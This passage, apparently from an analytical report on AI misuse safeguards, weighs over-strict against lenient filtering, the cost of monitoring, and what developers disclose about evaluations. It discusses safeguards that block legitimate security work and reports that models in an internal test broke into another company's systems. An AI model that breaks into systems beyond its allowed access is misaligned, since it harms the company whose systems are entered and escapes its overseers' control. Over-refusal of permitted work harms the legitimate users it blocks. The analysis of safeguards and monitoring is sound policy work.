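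Heath wants regular red-teaming focused on terrorism and a channel for companies and governments to share information about misuse. The activities he includes range from propaganda and financing to cyber and physical attacks. As with XGuard, a single score covering that whole range would mix propaganda value with operational uplift. CSIS recommends that the Center and other agencies compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model, which would measure uplift but not encouragement.

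### The cost of being too strict or too lenient

The drawbacks of strict safeguards are clearest in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier ones. It admits that they also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. Astra's monitors may also interrupt long tasks that seem unrelated to security.

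When few users intend harm, most of the people a filter blocks can be innocent. Suppose a filter checks a million conversations about laboratory work, and ten of them come from people who intend harm. If it stops nine of those ten and wrongly stops 1 percent of the rest, it blocks about 10,000 innocent conversations along with the nine. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the uplift the nine would have received. If they could have found the same information in a library, the filter has mostly inconvenienced students, but if one of them would have gone on to cause an epidemic, blocking the innocent conversations was justified.

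Strict safeguards also take money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models during training and testing adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company paused some training for two weeks that summer. Glazzard and colleagues warn that guarding against an unlikely weapon takes money and attention away from likelier attacks.

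Being too lenient may lead to deaths, but this harm is harder to see than the harm of being too strict. A blocked researcher can complain the same day, whereas a company may never learn that its chatbot helped an attacker solve a problem. User feedback will therefore tend to push developers towards weaker safeguards, though a single publicised attack could push them sharply towards stronger ones.

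Refusing to write propaganda, such as a terrorist group's slogans, inconveniences very few people, though historians and novelists may have good reasons to ask for it. Refusing to answer practical questions about chemistry or network security affects many more, because the same knowledge is useful in ordinary jobs. OpenAI now reports both how often its models refuse legitimate requests and how safely they handle harmful ones, and Astra improved on both.

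### What developers publish and what they withhold

Outsiders can judge these decisions only if developers explain them. Under STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, companies should disclose what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result influenced their decision. CSIS's list of what an evaluation should measure is broader, and a refusal rate covers almost none of it. The list includes the harmful outcome, the attacker and their existing resources, the obstacle that the model removes, the remaining physical barriers, and whether the same capability helps defenders.

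OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for releasing a model, but it may redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. Astra's report only summarizes the internal document on safeguards, because the full version could help attackers. Developers have good reasons to withhold such details, because others can use a description of a successful jailbreak to repeat it, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores may then reflect memorized answers.

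Secrecy also lets a company hide weak evidence. Protecting the public is a better reason for it than protecting intellectual property. Much of what readers need, such as the number of conversations in an extremism test, the definition of extremism, or how long the comparison group could search, would be of little use to an attacker. When details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can let independent specialists see the full evidence and publish their own conclusions. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

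Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after models in an internal test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The changes OpenAI has announced concern monitoring, security and keeping models under control, and don't include a threshold for terrorism or persuasion.
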